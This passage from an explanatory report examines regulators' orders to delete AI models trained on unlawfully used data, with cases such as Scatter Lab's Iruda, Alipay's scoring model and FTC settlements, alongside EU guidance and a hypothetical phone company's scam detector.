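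| Retrained the whole model | "We trained this version without the listed records." | Data list, code and seeds; fingerprint of the weights in use | That the model holds nothing about the person, since other people's calls may mention them |

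## When regulators order a model deleted

Removing 10 customers' details from a model makes sense only if the company had the right to train on everyone else's calls. If the customers' consent was invalid, or the company lied to get a regulator's approval, all the training data has to be removed and there may be nothing left to retrain on. The regulator can then issue a model deletion order, which requires the company to destroy the model. American lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement.

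Erasing only the recordings would let the company keep what it gained from them. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* argues that an algorithm's abilities come from the data it learned from, so full removal has to include the algorithm.

### Scatter Lab's chatbot

The Seoul start-up Scatter Lab ran two apps that collected users' messages from KakaoTalk, a South Korean messaging service. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the company used about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people to build Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It did not remove or encrypt names, phone numbers or addresses. Iruda chose its replies from 100 million messages written by women in their twenties.

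After complaints about Iruda's racist and homophobic remarks, the PIPC opened an investigation in January 2021. It found that the phrase "New Service Development" in the apps' terms was too vague for users to expect a chatbot, so Scatter Lab had used their messages beyond the original purpose. In April the PIPC found eight violations, fined the company 103.3 million won (about $93,000) and issued corrective orders, according to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*.

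Scatter Lab had already promised in January to discard Iruda's database and conversation model once the investigations ended (Koo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*). The case is therefore a precedent for applying privacy law to training data, but not for ordering a model's destruction. The company later released Iruda 2.0, which generates its replies and was trained on pseudonymized data, according to Asia Economy's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*.

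Users also sued Scatter Lab. On 12 June 2025 a Seoul court rejected the company's arguments that it had pseudonymized the data well enough and that the training was scientific research (Hogan Lovells, *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*). The court awarded each plaintiff between 100,000 and 400,000 won, and Scatter Lab appealed (Lee 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). If all 600,000 users had sued and been awarded the minimum, the company would have owed 60 billion won, about 580 times the PIPC's fine.

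### The order against Alipay

The PIPC went further on 22 January 2025. Kakao Pay, a South Korean payment service, had sent its users' data abroad to Alipay, which was calculating a score for Apple that predicted whether a customer had enough money for App Store purchases. According to the PIPC (2025), Kakao Pay sent data on about 16 million users in 2018 so that Alipay could build the scoring model. It then sent data every day from June 2019 to May 2024, covering about 40 million people in all. Many were Android users, for whom the score was irrelevant. The data included phone numbers, email addresses, account balances and recent payments.

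The PIPC found that Kakao Pay had no valid consent for these transfers and fined it 5.97 billion won. It fined Apple about 2.4 billion won for failing to tell users about Alipay's role. It did not fine Alipay but ordered it to destroy the model in order to address the root cause of the violations.

The PIPC ordered the model deleted because of how Alipay had obtained the data, so proof that the weights were anonymous would not have removed the grounds for the order. The PIPC's announcement does not suggest that the model contained anyone's data, and a model that turns a balance and a few payment counts into a score may well contain none. Lee and Swift (2025), in *South Korea redefines privacy accountability with Alipay as test case*, called the order a rare move against a foreign company.

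Kakao Pay challenged its own penalties and lost on 11 June 2026. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reported that the Seoul Administrative Court held that users had agreed to identity checks and bill payments but had not clearly consented to the scoring. The court also regarded Alipay as Apple's contractor, not Kakao Pay's, so Kakao Pay could not present the transfers as ordinary outsourcing. Kakao Pay's lawyers were considering an appeal later that month, according to Asia Economy's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat*. The lawsuit did not test the order to destroy the model, because the PIPC had addressed that order to Alipay.

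### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was the first to use this remedy. In its 2019 case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, it required the company to delete algorithms "that originated, in whole or in part, from" illegally collected Facebook data (Mintz, 2024).

Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, used customers' photos to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses. The FTC accused it of deceiving users about this and of keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum settled in 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required it to destroy:

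- within 30 days, the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts
- within 90 days, the numerical descriptions of faces it had derived from users who had not expressly consented
- within 90 days, "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" from the app users' biometric information

The clause on models has no exception for users who consented, so the company had to delete any model trained on even one photo from the app. For each item, the company had to give the FTC a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could also demand records and interview staff, and the order binds the company's successors for at least 20 years.

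Deletion later became a common part of the FTC's privacy settlements, including those with Amazon and Weight Watchers, but Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report a shift away from it. In 2025 the agency set aside an order against the AI company Rytr because it considered the order a burden on innovation (Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*). In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the face-recognition company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement required neither payment nor deletion. The same day, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deleting data and algorithms was among "the more extreme measures", though all options remained available.

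Clarifai deleted the 3 million OKCupid user photos and the models trained on them, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data, but confirmed to a member of Congress that it had deleted the models. Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

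The FTC cannot fine companies for the kind of violation it alleged against OkCupid. Without a deletion order, such a company mostly has to promise to behave properly in future. The case for model deletion is therefore stronger in the US than in South Korea or the EU, where regulators can impose large fines. The FTC still orders companies to delete data, though. In June 2026, it ordered an education technology company to delete data the company did not need (Mealey's, *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach*, 2026).

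### The EU's three situations after unlawful training

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB lists erasing a model as a last resort. An authority can fine the developer, temporarily limit its use of the data, or order it to erase the part of the dataset it used unlawfully. If erasing that part is not possible, the authority can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. It may consider the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible, and whether the developer could retrain the model.

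Suppose the phone company had trained on the 300,000 recordings, 15 per cent of its calls, that it had promised to delete after two years. An EU authority could order it to erase those recordings and retrain on the other 1,700,000. Under the wording of the Everalbum order, the company would have to delete the existing model in any case, although it could still train a new one on the lawful calls.

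The opinion then addresses what unlawful training means for later use of the model. It covers only training without a legal basis, not other breaches such as failing to inform people.

If the company that unlawfully trained a model keeps using it, and the model contains personal data, an order to erase the data also stops the company from using that data in the model. Without such an order, the authority decides case by case whether training and use have separate purposes and how far the lack of a legal basis for training affects the later use. A company that relies on legitimate interests has to count the unlawful training against itself when it weighs its interests against those of the people affected.

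A company that deploys a model developed by another company must be able to show that its own use is lawful. The EDPB expects the deployer to check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach, and to check more thoroughly where the risks are higher. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law, but the EDPB does not treat that declaration as conclusive. The developer may also have to tell the deployer about an erasure.

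The phone company could be in the deployer's position if it fine-tunes a public model. Even if it handled its own calls perfectly, it might have to reconsider its detector because a regulator ruled against the model's developer. Filters that the company cannot remove would count in its favour, but a company that downloaded the weights can usually remove the filters.

If the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the unlawful training should not affect its later use. The GDPR still covers any new personal data that users enter. The developer has to prove anonymity under the EDPB's test, and the EDPB secretariat (2025) warns in a presentation that "the bar is high".

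This lets a developer keep the benefit of unlawful training if the model passes the test. Alipay's scoring model might have passed. The opinion says that authorities can still take corrective measures against the original training, including erasing the model, but it does not explain how they could justify erasing something the GDPR no longer covers. A fine would be easier to justify for an authority that wants to deter a deliberate breach.

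### What an order cannot reach

A regulator can make a company destroy its own files, but copies may exist elsewhere. Scatter Lab shared AI models on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, from October 2019 to January 2021. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the models included 1,431 real messages revealing 22 first names and 34 locations. Anyone could have downloaded them in those 15 months, and deleting the models in Seoul would not have removed the downloaded copies.

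The Everalbum order binds people who act together with the company and know of the order, so it does not bind a stranger who has a copy of the model. Its deletion clause also does not mention copies that Everalbum's business customers might already have. Article 19 of the GDPR goes a little further by requiring a controller to tell each recipient about an erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. But a developer that published its weights does not know who the recipients are.

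Models trained on the first model's outputs are harder to classify. Suppose the phone company's detector writes 100,000 summaries of staged calls, and the company trains a smaller model on them. The smaller model has never processed a customer's call, but it has learned what the detector had learned about scams. Under the Everalbum wording, the company could argue that it had not developed the smaller model "using" customers' data. That argument would be weaker under the Cambridge Analytica wording, because the smaller model did originate in part from that data.

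If a company trained a smaller model on summaries written by the deleted model, the smaller model's treatment under the EDPB's approach would depend on whether it contains personal data. It might if one of the summaries repeated a memorized address. A regulator that wants to cover such models should say so in the order, and should limit the order to models that the company deliberately trained on the deleted model's outputs. Without that limit, the duty to delete could extend to any model whose developer had collected a few of the summaries from the web.

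Deleting a model cannot undo the effects it has already had. Apple used Alipay's scores to decide whether to approve payments and whether to charge for purchases singly or in batches, and destroying the model did not reverse those decisions. Clarifai deleted its models 12 years after it received the photos. By then a company may have made most of the money it will ever make from a model, and its engineers keep what they learned from building it.

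### The cost to the developer and the reason to plan for it

The phone company can plan for individual deletion requests. It pays for one retraining a year, or twelve if it retrains monthly, and its detector keeps running throughout. The effects of a deletion order come all at once. If only the old recordings were unlawful, the company pays for one retraining, which is less than it would pay for a year of monthly retraining, but it has no detector for some weeks. If all the recordings were unlawful, it loses the model and has no recordings to build another from.

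Separable training can reduce the cost of complying with a deletion order if the company groups its data by legal ground instead of purely at random. The 300,000 old recordings would fill 3 of the 20 shards, and retraining or dropping those 3 would cost at most €45,000. But some customers have both old and new calls, so a deletion request from one of them would affect two shards instead of one. Grouping also helps only if the regulator accepts partial removal. An EU authority has to consider it, but an FTC order might require deleting the whole system because some of its parts were trained on the wrong data.

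In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Min advises companies to "engineer for reversibility", so that they can trace and retract specific training data or destroy a whole model. This is sound advice, but the threat of deletion gives a company more reason to check its data before training than to invest in unlearning, because no regulator in these cases accepted adjusted weights as a substitute for deletion. An accurate record of where each recording came from and the company's grounds for using it could prevent a deletion order, and it costs far less than one retraining.

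The threat also has to be credible. A company that compares the FTC's 2021 and 2026 settlements may conclude that it can keep a model until someone complains and then delete it voluntarily.

### When a regulator withdraws an approved exception

Suppose the PIPC approves the phone company's project in April 2027, the detector goes into service in October, and the PIPC stops the project the following March on one of the grounds in Article 28-14. The company must stop processing personal data for the project and take the "necessary measures". BKL and Shin & Kim don't mention the trained model when they describe this article, and the PIPC doesn't mention it in its August release.

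If the weights are anonymous, the EDPB's reasoning would support the company's argument that running the finished model involves no personal data. But the Alipay order suggests that the PIPC might require the company to destroy the model anyway.

Much should depend on why the approval ended. If the company lied in its application, it never had valid permission to use the calls beyond their original purpose, and its position is close to Alipay's. The PIPC would have good reason to order the model destroyed. But the PIPC must also stop a project that can clearly no longer achieve its purpose, even if the company kept its promises. In that case the training was lawful when it took place. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. The same principle would protect an honest company here, but the company still could not ignore later deletion requests. The same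 problem arises when the temporary sandbox permits expire.

A company that honestly misjudged the risk falls between these cases, as does one that broke a single condition, for example by giving too many employees access. Deleting the model would be excessive if the extra access exposed nobody's data.

The company cannot retrain the model as a milder remedy, because it could use the recordings only with the approval it has just lost. Sharding does not help either, since every shard depends on the same approval. The company could still use the 20,000 calls from customers who consented to the pilot, so it should keep the pilot model trained on coded transcripts as a fallback. Even if that model catches only 60 of 100 staged scams, it is better than having no detector during the dispute.

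The Act also does not settle what happens to other phone companies that license the detector. They may have relied on an approval that the PIPC published, and the two law firms describe no duty to tell them that the approval has ended.

The PIPC could deal with most of this by attaching conditions when it approves a project. If the company obtained the approval dishonestly, the PIPC could require it to destroy the weights, recall licensed copies and delete models trained on the detector's outputs. If the approval ends for another reason, the company could keep the model only if an independent extraction test found no personal data in it. The phone company should propose such conditions in its application, before it spends €300,000 on a model it might have to delete.
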